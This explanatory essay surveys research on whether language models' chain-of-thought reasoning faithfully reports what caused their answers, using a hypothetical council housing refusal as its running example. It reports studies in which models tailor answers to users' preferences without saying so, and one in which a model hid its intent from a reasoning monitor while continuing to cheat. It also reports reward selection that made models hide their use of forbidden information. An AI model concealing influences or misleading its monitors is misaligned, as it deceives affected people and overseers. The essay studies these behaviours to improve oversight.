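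Gema and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of which side the user preferred, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, the way a retrieved document would arrive. This evidence was either a summary that stated the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers then counted how often answers that favored the user's side came with reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer.

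All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool result than when it came from the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference.

A low rate of disclosure matters little if the model hardly ever follows the preference, so Gema and colleagues also calculated

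unstated following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that say so).

If a model follows the preference in half its answers and says so in 40% of those, it follows the preference without saying so in 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). This rate was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the evidence, but they could not remove it. Answers matched a preference stated in the user's message 58% of the time, and one that the model had to infer from a tool result 43% of the time. If the evidence in the tool result had less influence, a larger share of the matching answers would be coincidences, and the model would have no influence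 to disclose. Part of the gap in disclosure may therefore reflect weaker influence instead of less open reasoning.

A council probably can't solve the problem by adding a sentence to its prompt. An instruction to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed the user's message without saying so, which is not a real improvement. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help either.

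### Altering the reasoning

Hint tests look for something missing from the text. A different group of tests asks whether the text that is there does any work.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

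The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written working. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the working, the model continued from the altered step and got 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The original question, with the correct number, was still in the model's input, so the written steps clearly affected its answer.

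Larger models seemed less faithful by these measures on most of the tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this finding came from a single family of models. Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness in hint tests across nine families. Larger models may have seemed less faithful partly because they can answer more questions without writing out the steps.

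In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied the effect of difficulty directly. They took questions a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model.

| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Continuations that ended in a wrong answer |
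|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had used numerical errors for the mathematics questions and verbal errors, such as a false claim that an option was impossible, for the others, so they swapped the two types. Verbal errors in school mathematics still led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered far more than the type of error. The pattern also appeared in a small Llama model, but it was weaker in a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, where fewer errors carried through to the answer.

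On easy questions, the model often reaches its answer regardless of what its written reasoning says, but on hard questions the answer depends on that reasoning. Jia and Mu see a problem in both cases, because a monitor learns little from the reasoning on easy tasks, and on hard tasks an error spreads before the monitor can step in. The second problem matters less to an outside reviewer, who reads everything afterwards and would find a written record of the mistake useful.

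It's hard to say how much a model's housing decision depends on its written reasoning. A model could plausibly get from Ms Marsh's short file to "Refuse" without writing out any steps, in which case its written reasoning might have little effect on the decision. A tool that had to work out a year of housing benefit from irregular payslips would need its written steps more.

Tests that alter the reasoning can also mislead by changing how the model operates. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of group conversations and asked whether an assistant should speak at that moment or stay silent. Without reasoning, the model chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning.

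If a researcher deletes a chain of thought and the answer changes, the model may have relied on the content of the reasoning, or it may just answer differently without a chain of thought. Deletion tests can therefore make reasoning look more faithful than it is. Mendi and Bent compare deleting the reasoning with replacing it with neutral filler, which helps separate the two explanations. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write itself, which makes the model's response hard to interpret.

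### Asking the opposite question

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using planted hints or corrupted steps, which are artificial. They wrote 4,834 pairs of ordinary yes-or-no questions. The second question in each pair reversed the first, so answering "Yes" to both or "No" to both was a contradiction.

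One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "No", with the explanation that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered "No" again, with the explanation that "south of" had no meaningful sense for places on different continents. It answered "No" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200. Neither explanation mentioned a tendency to answer "No". Each looks reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent.

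Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times and set a strict standard for calling a pair of questions unfaithful. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. It also had to lean towards "Yes" or "No" across similar questions, and that lean had to match the wrong answer on the version it usually got wrong. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

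The same two reasoning models did far worse on Chen and colleagues' hint test. The results are compatible because the hint test scores models only on answers that a hint has already changed, while the reversal test scores them on every pair, including the many where nothing has gone wrong.

Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards an answer and then produces reasons for it. Another possible explanation is that different wording leads it to recall different facts. In most of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates. But in a median of 18% of pairs, it cited the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

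Reversing the question is appealing for decisions about people because the reviewer needs neither access to the reasoning process nor knowledge of the right answer. But the two questions must be true opposites. Staying in the flat and leaving it could both be reasonable for Ms Marsh, so "yes" to both would prove nothing. "Was it reasonable to stay?" and "Was it unreasonable to stay?" would work better. If the model answered "yes" to both, and called the damp slight in one explanation and serious in the other, her adviser would have good reason to distrust the paragraph in her letter. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in matters of judgement, where several arguments may be valid.

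*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines the opposite case, where a model's conclusion changed and its reasoning perhaps should have changed too. Eight models answered 200 factual questions after seeing a document with a wrong answer. In one version, the model answered first and then received the document as a source the user had found. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

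In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document's answer in one version and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata measured how similar the two pieces of reasoning were, on a scale where texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. The average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model's conclusion stayed the same and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled in both versions that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted in only one of them that he might be a politician.

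The finding is striking but partly a product of the method. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". A model would use such phrases to explain whether it had trusted the document, so the comparison left out some of the most relevant words. The finding still supports a narrower conclusion, that an accurate list of facts about a case may explain very little about why the decision went one way, because the same list can precede either result. For example, a letter that correctly lists Ms Marsh's tenancy dates, her son's age and the state of the flat could have ended with "Grant".

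### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues argue from results like these that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's output unless someone verifies it by other means. They set four conditions, which the table applies to Ms Marsh's case.

| Condition | Meaning | How the reasoning could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | The text calls the damp slight, but the answer would be "Refuse" even if it said severe |
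| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the reasoning | The officer's remark settles the answer, and the text argues for it afterwards |
| Completeness | The text includes every critical cause | The end of the tenancy and the remark both matter, but the text mentions only the tenancy |
| Soundness | The steps meet the proper standards of reasoning | The text treats giving up a tenancy as proof that the flat was fit to live in |

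To be complete, the text has to include the important causes and relate them correctly, but it doesn't have to describe every calculation inside the model. This is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of being faithful enough for a purpose.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. A reviewer would do better to treat soundness separately. If the council's model really did assume that anyone who leaves a flat could have stayed, Ms Marsh would want to see that faulty assumption in the text.

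Truncation and corruption tests check relevance and dependence, while hint tests mainly check completeness, so a model could pass one kind and fail the other.

Barez and colleagues also examined how much other researchers rely on chains of thought. They took the 1,000 most recent papers on the subject, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify extracts. In 21.7% of the papers, a central method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 for medical papers and 3 of 13 for law and finance, though 13 papers are too few to say much about law. The sample ends a month after Chen and colleagues published their results, so it can't show whether researchers have since become more careful.

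### Is leaving out the hint the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests, which check whether a model's stated reasoning mentions a hint placed in its prompt, wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across a vast number of operations, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. If the reasoning omits the hint, the rest of it may still be accurate.

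Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the usual hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the text had apparently affected the answer. Mendi and Bent's result weakens this evidence, since removing all the reasoning may change an answer regardless of what the reasoning said. Zaman and Srivastava also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For one small Llama model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

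Next, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance for Google's Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness, because the model can mention the hint but often doesn't.

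The figure sounds better than it is. If each response has a probability p of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in k responses is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.13 and k = 16, the score is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A model that mentions the hint in roughly one response in eight could therefore score nearly 90%. Ms Marsh receives only one letter, so the relevant figure for her is one in eight. An auditor who can run the model many times would benefit more, because she would need only one mention to know what to investigate.

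For hints hidden in data tags or in the pattern of earlier answers, extra attempts made little difference for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the measure can distinguish true unfaithfulness from incompleteness. But a hint that the model mentioned once in 500 responses would also score only about 3% after 16 attempts, so the small models may mention these hints, but very rarely.

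Their strongest evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the model's reasoning. Suppose the probability of "Refuse" is 0.30 without the officer's remark. When the researcher adds the remark but keeps the reasoning the model wrote without it, the probability rises to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.10. When she removes the remark but inserts the reasoning the model wrote under its influence, which never mentions it, the probability is 0.55, so the effect through the reasoning is 0.25.

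Zaman and Srivastava made this calculation for the professor hint and found that the hint affected answers through the reasoning in every combination of their three small models and three sets of questions. The reasoning text therefore helped shape the answer rather than only justifying one already settled. It could move the model towards the hinted option, or away from the others, without mentioning the hint.

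They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. They also acknowledge that the model they used to detect mentions was unreliable, although their results held when they kept only texts with none of the hint's words. But the pattern in their best evidence should still worry Ms Marsh. If the remark led the model to describe the damp as slight, and that description led to "Refuse", the reasoning would satisfy causal dependence and still hide the remark that shaped it. For someone trying to challenge a decision, leaving out the deciding influence is a serious fault, whether researchers call the reasoning unfaithful or incomplete.

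Another reply, which Emmons and colleagues set out in 2025, is that a model's written reasoning tends to be informative when the model needs it to complete the task. If a task takes more steps than a model can manage internally, the model has to write some of them down, where a reader can see them. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results and Jia and Mu's difficulty results both support this view. Barez and colleagues accept that it may hold for some complex tasks, and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

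Reading the chain of thought is less reassuring when the influence is simple, because a model can defer to an officer's opinion without elaborate reasoning. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as a monitor, to detect when a model had tailored its answer to a preference. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, the monitor would rank them correctly 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought added at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the preference had come from a tool.

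Arcuschin and colleagues sensibly suggest using such text to look for reasons to doubt an output, not for proof that it is right. If the adviser finds the officer's belief that she left on purpose in the reasoning, that is useful, but the remark may have decided the case even if it doesn't appear there.

### Which models the evidence covers

The best-known figures come from models that developers have retired or replaced. Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and Lanham and colleagues mainly used a 2023 Anthropic model. Chen and colleagues' figures of 25% and 39% are for models from early 2025, and Arcuschin and colleagues' rates are for models of the same generation or earlier. Jia and Mu's paper is recent, but it covers three small, old models.

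Young tested models released up to early 2026, and in two families the newer ones scored higher, rising from 74.8% to 89.9% for DeepSeek and from 56.3% to 68.3% for Qwen. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking gave unfaithful pairs of answers more often than its predecessor (1.84% compared with 0.45%).

Gema and colleagues' August 2026 study uses the models closest to current systems. It includes DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, and the differences it found appeared in all of them. None of these studies covers the newest commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the tests on models whose raw reasoning the companies withhold.

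Results for older models still matter where public bodies use those models. The Home Office's asylum tools run on GPT-4o, the only model in Jeripity Venkata's study whose reasoning reliably changed when its conclusion did. That finding comes from 12 pairs of answers about facts such as a person's occupation, and nobody has published a similar test on asylum interviews.

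## Why do language models give reasons that are not the causes?

Hint tests show that a model can leave whatever changed its answer out of its explanation, but not why this happens. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate at once. Experiments have demonstrated some, mostly on small models or exam questions, while others are still conjectures.

### An explanation requested afterwards

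Suppose the officer had asked only for a decision on Ms Marsh, received "Refuse", and then typed "Why?" The software would have run the model on the conversation so far to produce a likely continuation. Nothing in that procedure makes the model check how it arrived at "Refuse".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a well-known example. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to add 36 and 59, and traced which internal components produced its answer, 95. One path estimated the total at about 92. Another used only the last digits to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its output described a different method: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

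A teacher would accept that explanation, but it leaves out the rough estimate. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so another part of the network might also have carried the 1. Still, the example shows that an explanation can be fluent and mathematically correct yet omit a path that helped produce the answer. We can't tell from one sum in one model how often this happens.

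While a model writes an explanation, it can draw on internal results from processing the earlier text as well as on the words themselves, so an accurate report is possible in principle. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small models to predict whether a phrase inserted into a question had changed their own answer. The correlation between the predictions and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the same models struggled to mention those phrases when explaining their answers. They may have learned which phrases tend to change their answers without observing their own computation.

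A council that asks for reasons months later could be worse off. If the council pastes the refusal letter into a newer model, that model has neither the earlier internal results nor the officer's remark, so it can only write reasons that fit the letter.

### What human text teaches

Anthropic suggests that a model may learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing sums "in its head". Textbooks often explain addition by carrying the one, while hardly anyone writes about estimating a total at about 92 and separately working out the last digit.

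The same could apply to housing decisions. Refusal letters usually state that the applicant gave up a suitable home, and very few state that the officer had already decided. A model trained on such letters would tend to give the suitable home as its reason, whatever caused it to output "Refuse".

This explanation is plausible and fits the addition example, but it is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers could train two models that differ only in the explanations they learn from, then compare how each describes its own arithmetic.

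### What ratings reward

Developers usually train a model further on ratings of its responses. People supply some of the ratings, and a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings, supplies many more. Both kinds of rating are based only on the text, so they can't distinguish a faithful explanation from one that merely sounds right.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) demonstrated the effect on small Llama models. In one task, the model chose a male or female pronoun in sentences such as one about a client who phones a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "his" or "her" service. The prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To measure how much the profession affected the choice, the researchers also ran each sentence with the profession replaced by a neutral word such as "person".

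Picking the response that the reward model scored highest out of 16 for each question, instead of taking a single response, raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The part of that share that depended on the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points. But the share of explanations that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%, so the explanations left out much of the added influence.

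In a second task, the prompt contained the solution to a maths problem and an instruction not to use it. The reward model gave correct answers higher scores, but lowered the score if the response mentioned using the solution. Only 1.7% of the highest-scoring responses mentioned using it, although having the solution still raised accuracy by 15 points. The gain was 18.8 points before selection, so selecting responses by score had not increased the cheating in this task, but it had made mentions of it even rarer. When Ferreira and colleagues trained models on the reward model's preferences, the gap between how often the models used the forbidden information and how often they mentioned doing so generally widened. It narrowed when the researchers also told the reward model whether the answer changed without that information.

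Commercial training may have the same effect on decision letters. This is a conjecture, but the incentive would be similar, because a rater comparing two drafts of Ms Marsh's letter would almost certainly prefer the one about tolerable damp to one that admitted relying on the officer's hunch.

Training can also change the chain of thought directly. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored the reasoning for signs of cheating. When training put too much pressure on the reasoning, the first model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. A developer who penalises worrying reasoning may therefore remove the evidence of bad behaviour without stopping it.

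### What rewarding correct answers does

Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, for example in mathematics, whether or not the reasoning is convincing. Researchers disagree about whether this training makes the reasoning more or less faithful.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models by placing a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of their reasoning. To pass, a model had to keep its reasoning and answer consistent or explain any change of position, and the planted argument had to make some difference. The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Comparisons within model families indicated that adding reinforcement learning to ordinary training on examples could reduce faithfulness even when accuracy did not fall. The test is harsh on a model that openly rejects the planted argument and returns to its original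 answer, because this also counts as a failure, and reinforcement learning may well make models better at doing this. But most failures came from contradictions between the reasoning and the answer, which this objection doesn't explain.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found nearly the opposite. In its sample, training with reinforcement learning was the strongest predictor of faithful reasoning. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek fitted the pattern, but Grok and Gemini models did not. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally fell during reinforcement learning of models that handle both images and text.

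*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such contradictions to differences in tests and models. That seems right, since a test of whether an answer needs its reasoning could easily rank the same models differently from a test of whether the answer and reasoning agree. There is good evidence that training changes faithfulness, but nobody can yet infer whether a model's reasons are more or less reliable from the fact that it was trained with reinforcement learning.

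### When the answer is settled early

Lanham and colleagues pointed out that a model's chain of thought does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it. The model may have reached its conclusion before the end of the chain.

Researchers can look for an early decision with a probe, a small program that predicts a model's answer from its internal activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) builds a simple probe from the activations just before the reasoning begins, averaging them separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no" and subtracting one average from the other. The probe then measures how closely the activations in a new run line up with this difference. If that predicts the answer well, information about the answer was present before the model wrote any reasoning.

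In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate probe on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also interrupted the reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately. They then used another model to check whether the unfinished reasoning already indicated an answer. They call reasoning "performative" if the probe or the forced answer shows the conclusion well before a reader could find it in the text.

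On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, much of the reasoning was performative. When one question asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe put more than 90% on one option before the reasoning began, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal prediction and its text developed together. Their rates of improvement differed by 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU.

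Even on MMLU, some of the reasoning was genuine. DeepSeek-R1 wrote less than half as many reconsiderations and changes of direction per step when it had been confident throughout as when it had not. In a question about Python code, it first favoured the answer for an old version of the language. It then noted that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point as the text.

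Probes can mislead, though. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a small model puzzles with several candidate answers and trained probes on its activations just before it named a wrong candidate. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word. In a different model answering MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to detect than the next candidate. The main finding of *Reasoning Theater* probably stands, because its setting is closer to the MMLU one and its forced answers don't depend on a probe.

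A model can also settle on an action before it writes out its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from activations whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They then altered the activations to push the model towards the other choice. This changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the task, and its reasoning often justified the new choice.

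These experiments show that models can settle some answers early, but nobody has shown this for housing decisions. An early answer doesn't make the stated reasons false, because the reasoning may still cite the fact that determined the answer.

Reading a model's reasoning more closely won't reveal which sentences affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about whether it had made a mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching that answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

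### Causes that are hard to put into words

Models are sometimes influenced by details that are easy to describe but irrelevant to the decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and then edited the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 runs when two variables in the line were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". It kept the story a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted".

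A housing file could contain similar triggers. For example, the model might have produced "Grant" if Ms Marsh had written that she "had to leave" instead of "left". No rule distinguishes between the two phrases, and a letter that gave the wording as the reason would look absurd even if that reason were true.

Other outputs may result from many small influences. Suppose the model scores "Refuse" and "Grant", and "Refuse" would be 0.6 behind without a hundred particular phrases in the file. If each phrase adds 0.01 to the score for "Refuse", it finishes 0.4 ahead. Removing any one phrase would still leave it 0.39 ahead, and changing the result to "Grant" would require removing more than 40. There would then be no short, true answer to which fact decided the result.

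Real influences also interact, so their effects wouldn't add up as neatly. Karvonen and colleagues found cases where small changes in wording changed an output for no apparent reason, such as the heroine of a story changing from Sarah to Anna. They excluded unstable cases like this from their main tests because they didn't expect anyone could predict them. Experiments have shown that irrelevant wording can change outputs, but it is unknown how often an important decision depends on many tiny influences.

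### A legal reason and an account of activations

Suppose a benefit is closed to anyone with more than £16,000 in savings, and a claimant has £17,200. "Her savings exceed the limit" is a complete reason for refusing her. Even a perfect account of the activations that led a language model to write "Refuse" would be a causal explanation of the output rather than a reason for refusing her.

| | "Her assets exceed the limit" | An account of activations |
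|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Her savings and a rule | Numbers inside a model during one run |
| What would make it false | She has only £15,000 | The numbers were different |
| Who else it covers | Everyone over the limit | Possibly nobody |
| How she could answer it | Show that £2,000 belongs to her mother | By disputing the measurement, which wouldn't help her claim |

The first statement can be true even if the savings had no effect on the model's decision. If the model refused because it misread £1,720 as £17,200, a perfect account of its activations would include the misreading. The second statement could then be true, but the refusal would still be wrong because her assets are below the limit.

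What happens inside a model can correspond to a reason that people could state. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal representation of Texas. When they replaced it with one of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. "Because Dallas is in Texas" was therefore both a good reason for the original answer and part of its cause. Šekrst argues that nobody who looked inside a model would find "a sentence-shaped reason waiting there to be transcribed". That is a fair warning, but it goes a little too far if it implies that a model's internals never correspond to anything people could state.

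A benefits model's stated reason could likewise meet the conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful explanation if a representation of "savings over the limit" actually led to "Refuse". But someone would have to show that it did, because the sentence in the letter would read the same either way.

### People also give reasons that are not the causes

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. The language models that learned to pick option B and then argued for it in detail behaved much the same way.

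Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely offer an invented explanation. Šekrst gives an example from Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected to treat epilepsy. Researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere of one patient, who got up and walked. The patient then gave a fluent explanation, even though the left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the instruction.

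Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such situations rely on common beliefs about what usually causes what. Shoppers believe that people choose stockings for their quality, so they mention quality. Language models may do much the same if, as conjectured, they learn explanations from human text. In both cases, one process can produce the choice and another the explanation, so the explanation can sound confident even if the process that produced it had no access to the cause.

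The comparison between people and models is weaker for deliberate decisions. An officer who looks up the savings limit, compares it with a bank statement and refuses the claim can usually report those steps accurately, because he took them consciously. A model can write out similar steps, but an outsider needs a test to know whether they affected its answer. The officer also remembers at least part of what he did and is still the same person when questioned a month later, while the council may have replaced its model by then.

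One advantage of models is that a reviewer can run one on Ms Marsh's file fifty times without the officer's remark, with no run affected by the earlier ones, whereas she can't make the officer forget his suspicion and decide again.

### Training models to explain themselves better

Training might also make explanations more faithful. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a model questions that included a cue, such as the user's opinion of the answer. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. The training rewarded the reasoning if the prediction was right. If it was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence and learned from the improved version.

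One user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut after a husband had said he was saving it, and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted the user's view and agreed, but presented the answer as its own moral judgement without saying that the user had influenced it. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still gave in to the user, but a reader could now see that it had. A similar sentence about the officer's remark would be very valuable in Ms Marsh's case.

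On one set of questions, the second model detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A model that attributed answers to every cue it saw would also raise the detection rate, but it would cause many false alarms. Across the tests with cues, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms improved by about 35 points.

The second model's accuracy improved much less, by only about 2 points, when Hase and Potts used more general changes, such as reversing a question or asking about a different object. Karvonen and colleagues cite the two figures as a sign that good results with planted hints may exaggerate how well a method works in general. That is probably right, but the figures don't show one trained model doing worse outside the hint setting, because Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two kinds of change and measured success differently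 for each. They saw no transfer from one kind to the other.

The training also worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The combined score for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. A council couldn't assume that a model trained to disclose "the officer thinks she left on purpose" would also disclose "the officer told me to disregard the GP".

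Cheah and colleagues used a simpler reward. The model earned it by mentioning an inserted phrase that had changed its answer, or by leaving out one that hadn't. This raised the correlation between a phrase's influence and whether the model mentioned it from near zero to as much as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but less well to new kinds of influence. Training on random phrases made a Llama model somewhat better at reporting the influence of a user's opinion, but didn't do so for a Qwen model. Training on opinions didn't help either model report the influence of random phrases.

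Karvonen and colleagues got broader improvements by training models to answer a narrower question, which was whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed their response. Models trained on a wide variety of real behaviour also became better at predicting the effect of planted hints, which were not in their training data. Training models to give open-ended explanations produced weaker and mixed results. Ms Marsh needs an open-ended explanation because she doesn't know about the officer's remark, so she can't ask whether removing it would have changed the result.

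## Can a true reason still leave a challenger without a remedy?

An explanation can be true without helping someone change a decision. Even if a model's stated reasons were perfectly faithful, a person who fixed the problem they described might apply again and get another refusal.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give people "counterfactual explanations", which say what would have led to a different decision instead of describing how the model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. This is the same kind of comparison as a counterfactual test, and the Court of Justice later suggested a similar approach for credit profiling. Wachter and colleagues wanted these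 explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

A computer can find such an explanation by searching for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the score she needs and d is the size of the change. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. Because £1,000 of income and one year in a job are not naturally comparable, the method divides each change by how much that fact typically varies between people.

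The fixed formula would have approved the refused applicant if she had not missed a payment, or if she had lived at her address for ten years instead of four. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, the first explanation shows her what to correct. If the record is right, only the second explanation is useful, and she would have to wait six years to act on it. Wachter and colleagues accept that a single counterfactual may point to a fact that is correct and unchangeable, and suggest offering several.

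A counterfactual that nobody can act on may still be good evidence. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one Black student who scored 28 on the exam, the smallest change that produced an average prediction was raising the score to 33.5 and changing the student's race to white. This shows the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the result depends on.

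### Reasons that lead nowhere

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this kind of advice treats facts as if people could change them one at a time. An applicant who needs a higher income may find a better-paid job, but the lender may then mark her down for having just started it. The lender may also have retrained its model before she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period, which would deal with the retraining but not with the new job. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, similarly object that a counterfactual gives people a target without the steps to reach it.

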